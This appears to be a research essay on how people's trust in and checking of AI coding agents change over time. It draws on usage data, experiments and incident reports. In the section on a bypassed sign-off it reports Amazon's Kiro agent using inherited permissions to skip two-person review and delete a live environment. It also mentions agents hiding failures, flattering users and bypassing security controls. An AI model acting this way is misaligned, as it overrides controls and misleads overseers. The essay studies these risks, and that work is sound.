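Changes in how people use Claude Code over time also have two possible explanations. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, compared users with different amounts of experience. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while the most experienced did so in more than 40%. Interruptions rose as well, from about 5% of turns among newer users to about 9% among experienced ones. (A turn is the work the agent does in response to one message.)

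Anthropic suggests that the first change reflects users steadily coming to trust the agent. It adds that Claude Code then asked about every action by default, so some users may only have been adjusting the product to their preferences.

Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users interrupt more often during complex tasks and when something seems unusual. Complacency alone would not easily explain this, since users must be watching at least some of the time to stop an agent halfway through a task. They may have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong. That could be a better use of their attention, particularly if they hardly read the approval prompts.

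But more interruptions do not necessarily mean more oversight. Users who have turned on automatic approval can object only by interrupting, so some of the extra interruptions may replace refusals they would once have made at a prompt. There may even be fewer objections in total. If a turn contained ten prompts and users independently refused 3% of them, they would refuse at least one prompt in about 26% of turns. If interruptions in 9% of turns replaced those refusals, users would step in much less often. The ten prompts are an assumption, and the 3% comes from the August announcement, so this calculation shows only what is possible.

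Experienced users may also give the agent harder work, which creates more occasions to interrupt it. People who found the agent unreliable may have stopped using it early, so the experienced users who remain may have been more willing from the start to let it run.

To distinguish complacency from a change in how people supervise, researchers would need to know what share of an agent's errors users catch as they gain experience. Experienced users have become complacent if they miss a larger share than beginners and the harm from those errors outweighs the time saved. If they catch the same share with less effort, they have found a better way to supervise. The February study recorded how people supervised but not which errors they missed. The August experiment recorded misses only at permission prompts, so it could not test people who let the agent run and watch it.

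Workers' own accounts are compatible with both explanations. In 2025, researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 319 people who use generative AI in their jobs and collected 936 examples of how they had used it. People reported less critical thinking when they had more confidence in the AI, and more when they had more confidence in themselves, which is consistent with complacency. They also said their thinking had shifted towards verifying information, fitting the AI's answers into their work and overseeing the task, which is consistent with a move from doing the work to supervising it.

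The survey cannot show that confidence in AI causes people to think less, because people may be most confident in it on easy tasks that need little thought anyway. It also relies on people's accounts of their own thinking, which can be inaccurate. Most of the novices in the hiring test, for example, had overstated how closely they usually worked with agents.

Whether watching can replace approval also depends on whether the error can be undone. A developer who sees an agent editing the wrong part of the program can stop it and lose a few minutes' work. The user whose agent deleted 15 years of family photographs learned of the mistake after the folder was gone. A check on an action like that is useful only before the agent acts, and at that stage Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands.

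## How failures go unnoticed and feed back into trust

A silent failure in code can go undiscovered for weeks, whereas a dangerous command usually leaves damage that someone eventually finds. Until someone discovers the silent failure, the developer who accepted the code will count that code as one of the agent's successes.

### Code that passed the checks

Dissanayake and colleagues followed their interviews with an experiment on silent failures. Thirty-six programmers each used a coding agent to write six short Python functions, such as one that totals members' charges. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two, it had an obvious fault that made the automatic checks fail, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the last two, it had a silent defect, which passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic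 functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

They fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases they missed (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Most participants did try to check the code, as this breakdown of the 71 cases shows.

| What happened | Cases |
|---|---|
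| Relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but one unrelated to the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In the billing task, for example, the function had to add approved charges, subtract refunds and leave out cancelled charges. The agent's code ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example could miss this error, and so could a sensible test with a cancelled charge. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should be zero.

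Nine of 12 participants fixed that defect. In another task, where the code merged back-to-back classes into one, only one of 12 fixed the defect. Average confidence was high in both tasks, at 4.50 and 4.08. Detection varied so much by task that the overall figure of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted.

Beginner programmers fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Participants' experience with AI agents made no detectable difference to the share they fixed.

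Participants also fixed more silent defects after they saw how their first three solutions had performed, up from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. They were no more likely to make extra checks in the second round, but they were better at recognising a defect when a check revealed one. Their confidence hardly changed. Some of the improvement may come from practice or from suspicion of the experiment. One participant thought "there might be a trap in the questions".

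A visible failure might also make people more careful. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 (9%) when a correct task came in between. A single success may be enough to make people relax, but only six people had the correct task in between. The 9% is also oddly low, since participants who had not yet met the visible failure in that round fixed 39%. If the failure's effect had worn off, detection should have returned to about that level. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

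It also contrasts with the life-support experiment by Manzey and colleagues, in which students learned to distrust the aid after one early wrong diagnosis and kept checking thoroughly for two hours. One possible reason is that the automatic checks caught the programmers' visible failures for them, so some programmers may have learned to trust the checks.

### The failures users know about

The researchers in that experiment introduced the defects themselves. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) examines what goes wrong in ordinary use, drawing on 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities. An AI classifier picked out 4,367 posts in which users described an agent handling a task in a way they had not wanted. The paper groups these failures into 23 kinds, from excessive flattery to bypassing security controls.

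Seventy-three experienced users of agents then read short scenarios, each showing one kind of failure. Every participant judged five kinds of failure and said whether they had experienced each one, how serious it was and how easy it would be to notice.

Participants tended to think the more severe kinds of failure were harder to notice. Across the 23 kinds, the correlation between severity and ease of noticing was −0.61. Bypassing security controls and exposing private information got the highest severity ratings. More people had experienced the kinds that seemed easier to notice, with a correlation of 0.46. For example, 15 of 17 people had seen an agent give in to a user against the evidence, but only one of 14 had seen an agent expose private information.

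These ratings reflect the perceptions of 14 to 17 people for each kind of failure. The study did not measure how often users notice real failures, and people may rate a failure as more serious partly because it seems hard to catch.

The link between noticing failures and experiencing them may exist because noticeable failures are more common, or because people only know about the failures they noticed. A user whose agent switched off a security control without their knowledge could honestly answer that this had never happened to them. Reddit posts have the same limitation, because people don't complain about failures they haven't discovered.

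People may also forget failures they did notice. Before reading the scenarios, participants tried to recall a time an agent had let them down, and only 36 of the 73 described a specific failure of the kind the researchers were studying. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery or apology, although 13 of the 16 people who later read about it said they had experienced it.

### How reliable an agent looks

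Suppose a user counts every result as a success unless they notice an error. The agent will then appear to succeed at this rate:

perceived success = 1 − (error rate × share of errors noticed)

An agent that is right 90% of the time makes ten errors in 100 tasks. A user who notices 90% of them sees nine errors, so the agent looks 91% reliable. A user who notices 39%, the share of silent defects that the programmers fixed, sees about four, so the same agent looks 96% reliable. (The programmers noticed slightly more defects than they fixed, which would lower the second figure by about half a point.)

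An update can make an agent more reliable while increasing the share of its errors that go unnoticed. Suppose an agent makes ten errors in 100 tasks, and the developer notices all five of the obvious errors but only two of the five silent ones. The agent is right 90% of the time but looks 93% reliable. An update then removes four of the obvious errors, so the agent is right 94% of the time and looks 97% reliable. The developer is correct that it has improved, but half of its remaining errors now go unnoticed, compared with three in ten before.

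Missed errors also make further checking seem less worthwhile. Suppose each error costs $200, and a check takes $5 worth of time and finds 39% of errors. If the true error rate is 10%, a check saves $7.80 on average, so it is worth making. But a developer who has noticed only 3.9 errors per 100 tasks will value a check at about $3 and stop checking. After that, they notice only the errors that become obvious without a check. If one in ten errors does, a check seems to be worth only 78 cents. The agent now looks 99% reliable, so the developer trusts it more even though it has not changed.

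Users could correct for this if they knew what share of errors they catch. Someone who finds 3.9 errors in 100 tasks and knows that they catch 39% of errors can divide 3.9 by 0.39 to get the true error rate of 10%. The programmers' high confidence suggests that people seldom know this share.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) proposes planting known errors in an agent's output to estimate how many real errors reviewers miss. If a reviewer catches eight of 20 planted errors and finds four real ones in 100 tasks, the agent probably made about ten real errors in those tasks. The estimate is good only if the planted errors are about as hard to find as the real ones. Detection ranged from 8% to 75% across the six programming tasks, so a careless choice of planted errors could make the estimate badly wrong.

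The formula also leaves out correct results that the user mistakes for errors. Suppose a developer notices 39% of an agent's 10 errors but also wrongly rejects 10% of its 90 correct results. The developer will count about 13 failures, so the agent will look 87% reliable when it is actually 90% reliable. Missed errors raise trust above the agent's true reliability only when they outnumber the correct results that the user mistakes for errors.

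Silent errors may also surface together. If, for example, a customer audits the accounts and finds six old bugs in one week, the developer may conclude that the agent has suddenly got worse, even if its error rate has not changed.

### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, Lee and See's example of overtrust, had several safeguards against navigation errors, and all of them failed. *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), explains how.

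The ship left Bermuda for Boston around noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. About 52 minutes later, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its heading and speed without correcting for wind or current. The receiver gave a one-second series of chirps and displayed the codes "SOL" and "DR" on a screen three inches high. The three officers who kept watch knew what the codes meant, but all testified that they had not seen them. The receiver could also have set off a separate alarm, but nobody had connected one.

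The autopilot's software did not detect the change, so it kept steering by the estimated position while the wind and sea pushed the ship west. The crew had five other ways to discover the error.

| Safeguard | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| Alarm for unreliable positions | It compared the GPS position with the autopilot's own estimate, and both now came from the same heading and speed readings |
| Hourly positions plotted by hand | The officers copied them from the GPS |
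| The captain's visits to the bridge | The captain looked at the plotted positions and a radar map that also relied on the GPS |
| Depth alarm | The crew had left it at zero metres, the harbour setting, instead of the usual three |
| Loran-C, a separate radio navigation system | It appears to have worked throughout, but the officers did not properly compare it with the GPS |

The drift averaged about half a mile an hour. The navigator expected the GPS and Loran-C to differ by half a mile to a mile near Bermuda anyway, so a comparison might have looked normal for the first hour or two. By the second afternoon, the difference should have been obvious. The chief officer testified that comparisons at 5 pm and 6 pm showed the two systems about a mile apart, which is hard to believe because the ship was probably more than ten miles off course. The NTSB concluded that the officers were not deliberately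 cross-checking the two systems.

At about 6:45 that evening, the chief officer saw a radar target where the buoy at the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes should have been, and took it for that buoy. It was probably another buoy, which marked a wreck about 17 miles west of the lanes. Glare from the setting sun hid it from view, but he trusted the GPS display and thought he didn't need to confirm the buoy by eye.

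The second officer, who took over at 8 pm, never saw the next buoy but told the captain it had come into view. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts reported high red lights, which were on Nantucket Island, and later blue and white water ahead. The second officer acknowledged both reports and did nothing. At 10:25 pm, the ship ran aground about 17 miles from where the officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

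The hourly plots took effort and looked like supervision, but they could not reveal the error because they used the same source as the display they were meant to check. Many of the programmers' checks had the same weakness. A developer who asks an agent to review its own code runs a similar risk.

The NTSB suggests that the officers had come to believe they did not need a second source because GPS had been reliable for three and a half years. Besides this complacency, it blames the cruise line's training, the design of the navigation system and the procedures for using it, and the second officer's failure to act on the warning signs.

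### A sign-off that an agent bypassed

Human review can also fail because it never takes place. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* describes a December 2025 incident at AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business. Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, was supposed to fix a bug. AWS normally required two people to approve changes to live systems, but Kiro had inherited an engineer's elevated permissions, which let it bypass that rule. It decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on, and a service in mainland China went down for about 13 hours. This was at least the second such disruption within months, and Amazon tightened its review requirements only afterwards.

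No reviewer looked at this change, so the incident is evidence about how companies set up reviews rather than how well people carry them out. The outage was easy to notice, but the fault in the safeguard was hidden. Anyone at AWS who assumed that two people approved every change would have trusted the agent's work too much. Even a second reviewer might not have stopped the deletion, since Anthropic's 1,053 testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

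Another case in the same collection was a silent failure. Lovable's agent, which builds web applications, wrote a login check with its logic reversed, so it blocked authorised users and let unauthorised ones in. Nothing caught the flaw while the applications were being built or published, and more than 170 went live with it. One of them exposed 18,697 user records. Testing the check once as an authorised user and once as a stranger would probably have revealed the flaw.

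In 152 of the collection's 695 incidents (22%), nobody noticed an error before it affected later actions or other people. This is not the share of agents' failures that go unnoticed, because many of the incidents involve chatbots that take no actions, and the collection can include only failures that someone eventually discovered and made public.

### Losing the skill to check

The *Royal Majesty*'s second officer had learned to use the navigation system by reading manuals, watching colleagues and operating it under supervision in routine conditions. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997), a letter to the cruise line, observes that this probably gave the officer very little experience with malfunctions. The manufacturer offered classroom and simulator training, but the ship's owner had not bought any.

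This is another of Bainbridge's "ironies of automation". People need skill to deal with automation's failures, but they get much of that skill from routine work, and they do less of that work as automation takes over more of it. One user interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said, "my coding skills are getting rusty because I generate everything from AI".

An agent can also look better to users as they lose skill, because they catch fewer of its mistakes. In the experiment, advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent defects and intermediate ones fixed 39%. If an advanced programmer's skills declined to the intermediate level, an agent that is right 90% of the time would seem about 96% reliable to them instead of 94%.

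It is less clear whether using AI causes such a decline. The best direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI systems mark possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres, comparing examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away.

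*Augmentation or erosion?* gives the Polish figures as the share of examinations that found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The Norwegian figures are the share that found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | Without AI, after using it |
|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 36.3% |

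Chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall of six percentage points in Poland (plausible range 1.6 to 10.5). But the study was not randomised, and the doctors may have seen different patients in the two periods. The later examinations also took place while the centres were using AI routinely. Doctors used to waiting for the AI to mark something may have looked less carefully without it because of that habit, rather than because they had lost skill.

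Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either group once the AI was gone. The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they used it (39.5%), but this gain did not clearly last. The trial was too small to rule out a moderate loss of skill. The experienced doctors' results are compatible with anything between a fall to about 23% and a rise to about 31%, and three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on another study of AI-assisted colonoscopy, by Okumura and colleagues, is also more reassuring than the Polish study.

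The colonoscopy studies may be a mild test of Bainbridge's argument, because the doctors still carried out every examination themselves. A developer who hands whole tasks to an agent gives up much more practice. Someone who has always worked with an agent may never have learned to do the work without one. Neither colonoscopy study could detect this, because both tested doctors who already knew how to do the job.

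### When approvals become training data

Weak checking could also change the agents. Developers commonly train models further on people's judgments of their output. Mitchell and colleagues argue that if tired or inattentive users approve work without examining it, and developers treat those approvals as evidence of success, training will reward whatever wins approval. It could reward confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which would make the next version harder to check.

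The formula for perceived success shows how this could happen. Suppose people approve any work in which they notice no error, and a developer is comparing two versions of an agent. One version is right 90% of the time and reports its work so plainly that people notice 90% of its errors, so they approve 91% of its work. The other is right 85% of the time, but its reports are so polished that people notice 39% of its errors, so they approve 94% of its work. Training that rewards approval would favour the worse version, even if nobody intended that and the agent was not trying to deceive anyone.

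Mitchell and colleagues propose this feedback loop in a position paper without new data. They cite research showing that people prefer and trust models that flatter them, and that agents sometimes conceal failures from users. These findings make the loop plausible, but they do not show that careless approvals have made any agent worse.

The argument also depends on how developers train agents. If the reward comes from tests of the finished code, inattentive users influence it less, but the agent can learn to pass incomplete tests, such as the checks that every silent defect in the programming experiment passed. Mitchell and colleagues accept that human approval can be useful in training, provided developers compare it with independent measures of how well people are checking. For example, a developer could have experts re-examine a random sample of approved work from each new version. If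 the share of approved work that is wrong kept rising as training on approvals continued, that would be evidence for the loop.

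## Whether one stage leads to the next

A developer who distrusts an agent has more reason to check its work, just as the operators in Lee's pasteurisation study looked more often at automation they did not trust. If lost trust leads to complacency, something must stop distrustful users from checking. They might tire of checking, or their distrust might fade. Complacency might instead have a different cause.

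### A chain, a fork or a loop

In the *chain*, each stage causes the next. For example, a developer might lose trust in an agent in March, ignore its good work in April, give it the wrong tasks in May, and by June approve its changes without reading them.

In the *fork*, under-use, misuse and complacency all result from poor calibration and can occur in any order. A developer who cannot tell local bugs from distant ones may reject good fixes and accept bad ones in the same week. A more skilled colleague using the same agent may reject good fixes without accepting bad ones.

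In the *loop*, the agent first does well, so the developer checks less. Then the developer discovers a serious error, loses trust and checks everything until another run of successes makes checking seem unnecessary again.

| Account | Order of events | What a loss of trust does to later checking |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | Under-use, then misuse, then complacency | Eventually reduces it |
| Fork | No fixed order | Little by itself; mistakes depend on what the user can tell about the agent |
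| Loop | Complacency, then distrust, then recovery | Increases it for a while |

More than one account could be true of the same person. For example, a developer's trust might rise and fall in a cycle while they confuse two kinds of bug throughout. But the accounts differ on what follows a loss of trust, so the most useful evidence comes from studies that measure the same people repeatedly.

### How trust falls and recovers

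Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, followed people through 60 questions answered by a simulated AI. For each one, they saw the AI's answer and stated confidence, decided whether the answer was right, and bet up to ten cents on their decision before learning whether they were correct. Higher confidence usually meant an answer was more likely to be right, but after the tenth question one group saw five answers that were confident and wrong.

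That group then bet five cents on average and judged 78% of answers correctly, compared with seven cents and 89% for people who had not seen those answers. Correct answers with low stated confidence also lowered bets, but by less.

A further experiment varied the number of confident wrong answers.

| Confident wrong answers | Average bet, up to question 40 | Average bet, after question 40 | Judged correctly, up to question 40 | Judged correctly, after question 40 |
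|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6 cents | 6.8 cents | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2 cents | 6.4 cents | 87% | 88% |
| 5 | 5.4 cents | 5.3 cents | 86% | 90% |
| 9 | 5.6 cents | 5.8 cents | 72% | 84% |

After nine wrong answers, people got much better at judging the AI again, but their bets hardly recovered. A single wrong answer lowered bets by an amount that could be due to chance.

Dhuliawala and colleagues treat the bets as a measure of trust, but people bet on their own verdicts about whether the AI was right. Someone who was sure it was wrong could bet all ten cents. Smaller bets suggest that people had become unsure when the AI was right, which is poor calibration and fits the fork. The experiment could not measure complacency, because people had no way to check an answer before betting. Sessions also lasted only about seven minutes.

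The timing of errors also affects trust. In *Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid* (Sanchez, 2006), people operated a simulated farm vehicle with an imperfect collision-avoidance aid. They trusted the aid less and thought it was less reliable when its errors were more recent. Other research has found that errors reduce trust more when they happen early, while trust is still forming.

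Both findings can be true. A user who rates an agent by its share of successes will give it 67% if it first fails on its third task, and 98% if it first fails on its 51st. After 51 tasks with one failure, the rating is 98% regardless of when the failure happened. Sanchez's result implies that people give recent errors more weight than this calculation does, so their trust should recover as time passes after an error, as the loop predicts. An early error can still have a lasting effect if it makes the user stop using the agent.

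*Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) examined a robot that failed repeatedly while working with people. People's trust after a failure depended on the kind of failure, the robot's awareness of it, and how much they had trusted the robot just before. The number of earlier failures made no detectable difference, but the analysis already controlled for trust just before each failure, which earlier failures may have lowered. The result therefore doesn't rule out distrust that builds up over repeated failures.

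### People who start out distrustful

The best evidence on what distrustful people do comes from *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (Chung and Yang, 2024). In the study, 130 people steered a drifting circle back to the centre of a screen while looking for threats in drone photographs. An automated detector announced "Danger" or "Clear" at the start of each of 100 ten-second rounds, and was right 62% to 70% of the time, depending on the group. People could follow it without checking or switch screens to look at the photographs, which interrupted their steering. After each round, they learned whether the detector had been right and rated their trust in it.

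Chung and Yang sorted people by their trust ratings alone and found three patterns.

| Pattern of trust | People | Checked the photographs | Followed blindly | Detection score (out of 500) | Steering score (out of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed steadily with the detector's results | 91 | 51% | 42% | 387 | 695 |
| Low throughout | 25 | 78% | 18% | 402 | 562 |
| Swung widely | 14 | 54% | 40% | 375 | 712 |

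The distrustful group checked most, which is the opposite of complacency. Their extra checking did not measurably improve their detection scores, and they scored about 11% lower overall than the steady group because they steered worse. Distrust therefore led to a form of under-use, as the chain predicts, but not to complacency, the chain's last stage. Half an hour may be too short for people to tire of checking.

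Most of this distrust seems to have existed before the experiment. In a questionnaire beforehand, the distrustful group reported lower expectations of automation. Chung and Yang also fitted a model to each person's ratings. The average fitted values for the distrustful group imply that trust started at about 0.18 out of 1 and would end at about 0.15 with a detector that was right 66% of the time. For the steady group, trust would go from 0.64 to 0.66. Experience with the detector hardly changed either group's trust, which fits a difference between kinds of user better than a progression from one stage to the next.

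The 14 people whose trust swung widely are weak evidence for the loop, because the model, which raises trust after a success and lowers it after a failure, predicted them worst. They may have reacted to something other than the detector's results, or reacted far more strongly to the latest result than the model allows. Chung and Yang report only how often each group checked overall, so it is unclear whether these people checked more when their trust was low.

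The patterns are fairly well established. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) described them first. *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) found them again among 45 people who searched 100 sites with advice from a drone.

### From one task to the next

Studies of AI tools used for several tasks also give more support to the fork. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people work with a simulated AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures. The AI's accuracy differed between tasks, but people partly carried their beliefs about it from one task to the next. Someone whose estimate of its accuracy was ten points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate three to four points higher.

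Suppose one developer has just used an agent for local bugs and thinks it is 95% reliable, while a colleague has used it for distant bugs and thinks it is 55% reliable. If their beliefs carry over at the same rate, they will start a new kind of task with estimates 12 to 16 points apart. One could then under-use the agent and the other misuse it, although neither has seen it do the new task. Their estimates cannot both be right, though some carry-over is sensible because an AI that is good at one task is often good at another.

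People also changed their beliefs only about half as much as the evidence warranted. If an agent's results justified lowering an estimate from 90% to 70%, people would lower it to about 80%. Slow learning like this can cause both misuse and under-use, as in Gao and Lee's model.

Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, nearly all users of language models, about plausible but false output. About half said it had not changed their trust, 20% reported a small drop and 31% a significant one. Some varied their trust with the stakes, and one who had lost trust now questioned things "much more". This last comment again suggests that distrust increases checking, but each person answered only once, and some lost trust during the survey when they saw an example of a false answer.

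Anthropic's comparison of Claude Code users comes closest to tracking an agent's users over time. The share of sessions in which users approved everything automatically rose with experience, and The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the increase as steady. An average can hide the dips after failures that the loop seems to predict. If each user's share swings between 20% and 60%, but at different times, the average can stay at 40%.

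More direct evidence for the loop is the short-lived vigilance that programmers showed after a visible failure, but it rests on few cases.

### One faulty aid among several good ones

Failures can also cause under-use because distrust of one aid can spread to others. *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) describes a 2010 experiment by Keller and Rice. Participants flew a simulated unmanned aircraft and monitored two gauges, each with its own automated aid. When one aid was unreliable, they trusted the reliable one less.

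The faulty aid made up half of that system, so later experiments added more aids. *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice, 2013) used eight gauges. One aid was 70% reliable and the other seven were perfect, but participants depended less on the perfect ones too. False alarms had a larger effect than misses.

Rice and colleagues also ran two online studies, in which 94 people imagined a flight and 120 imagined a trip in a rental car. Some were told that the oxygen masks dropped by mistake or that the car's fuel light was faulty. They trusted unrelated devices less than people who imagined the same trip without the fault. However, people who report less trust on an imagined trip may not act differently on a real one.

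We would expect some distrust to spread between aids when users cannot tell which one is at fault. Eight aids like those in the gauge experiment are right about 96% of the time on average, so a user who applied that average to all of them would slightly underrate seven and badly overrate one, leading to under-use of the seven and misuse of the one. But users' inability to identify the faulty aid does not fully explain the spread, because in one experiment feedback on each component's performance reduced it without eliminating it.

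Distrust does not always spread from one automated system to others. In *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022), 82 students controlled the lights in four rooms of a simulated smart home. All four automated systems worked perfectly at first, then the living-room system began to fail 40% of the time.

When each room had its own voice assistant, students lost trust only in the faulty system. When all the rooms shared one voice, trust in the faulty system fell from 47 to 21 out of 100, while trust in the others rose from about 46 to 65. The others may have looked better in comparison with the faulty one. In both groups, students used the faulty system less but did not abandon the others.

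Lopez and colleagues, whose students could work at their own pace, suggest that time pressure and extra tasks may explain why distrust spread in earlier experiments. Experience may also matter, since people tended to judge each component separately in the only three studies they reviewed that lasted several days, including Lee and Moray's pasteurisation experiments.

If a user's distrust spread from one agent to another, it would link the stages in a different order from the chain. A developer might accept a coding agent's faulty fix, discover the damage, and then ignore sound warnings from a separate reviewing agent. Misuse of the first agent would have caused under-use of the second. This order is closer to the loop, in which distrust follows a failure that the user did not catch.

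### Turning the safeguards off

Caution can also lead to less checking if it causes too many interruptions. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, when Claude Code still asked for permission by default, 25% of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips those requests. About 62% of users had at some point used that mode or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions that can run programs or delete files.

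Nearly half of command-line users of Claude Code had also written a standing rule that let certain shell commands run without a permission prompt, and this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of the rules were so broad that they let an agent do almost anything.

This is the best evidence for a necessary step in the chain, from caution to no checking at all. But the caution came from Anthropic's choice of default, and users who turned the prompts off may have trusted the agent from the beginning. The figures do not include what users thought of the agent before they changed the setting, or whether they had recently seen it fail.

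They do not show why users changed it either. Some may have been tired of clicking, and others may have been working on a disposable copy of their code, where a bad command could do little harm. A prompt that takes five seconds to read can also hold up an agent for an hour if the developer is at lunch, so even someone who distrusts the agent has a reason to remove the prompt. The announcement's only evidence about motive is that one customer, the payroll company Gusto, adopted the automated check to end "permission fatigue" that was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the prompts.

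The figures also don't show how many people usually work without prompts. If 10% of users always bypassed them and each ran three times as many sessions as other users, they would account for 25% of sessions. The 62% includes anyone who made one of these choices even once.

Each user's history would help distinguish the accounts. If the chain is right, users should turn prompts off after a period of distrust, when they have been refusing many of the agent's actions. If the fork is right, whether users turn prompts off should depend mainly on the user and the project. If the loop is right, users should turn prompts off after a run of successes and back on after a visible failure.

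### A study that could separate the accounts

None of these studies tracked the same people's trust, reliance and checking over months of agent use. Even Mittal and colleagues, who asked people how a failure affected their willingness to delegate similar tasks, relied on what participants remembered or imagined.

A better study would follow developers using the same agent for about six months, randomly assigning them to see a harmless but obvious failure in the first month, in the fourth month, or not at all. Half of each group would also learn how reliable the agent is on each kind of task. Researchers would ask developers every week how much they trust the agent, and separately record which fixes they accepted and how they checked them. Researchers would also plant harmless silent errors throughout the study to test whether the developers' checks caught them.

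| Account | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Chain | Developers who met an early failure trust the agent less, then use it badly, and end up catching fewer planted errors than those who met none |
| Fork | Reliability figures for each kind of task reduce both under-use and misuse, whenever the failure came |
| Loop | Developers catch more planted errors for some weeks after the failure, then return to their earlier rate |

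The number of approval prompts should vary at random too. If developers who got more prompts turned them off more often, but trusted the agent no more than the others did, that would support the idea that safeguards wear people out.

Parts of this design already exist. *Missing Pieces* (2024) followed gig drivers over time in their real work and varied how an AI aid presented uncertainty. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) measured how students' trust changed when they first used GitHub Copilot, and looked for the reasons. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) measured AI agents' trust by how much less they paid to check a teammate with a good record than the same model did without memory. Researchers cannot erase a developer's memory, so they would have to compare developers randomly assigned different histories.

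The study would need to be fairly large. With 100 developers in each group and one planted error per developer per week, a fall from 50% to 35% in the share of errors caught would be barely distinguishable from chance in a single week. Combining several weeks would make smaller changes detectable, but could hide a rise in vigilance that lasts only a day or two. With too many planted errors, developers would also come to expect them and keep checking an agent they would otherwise have stopped watching.
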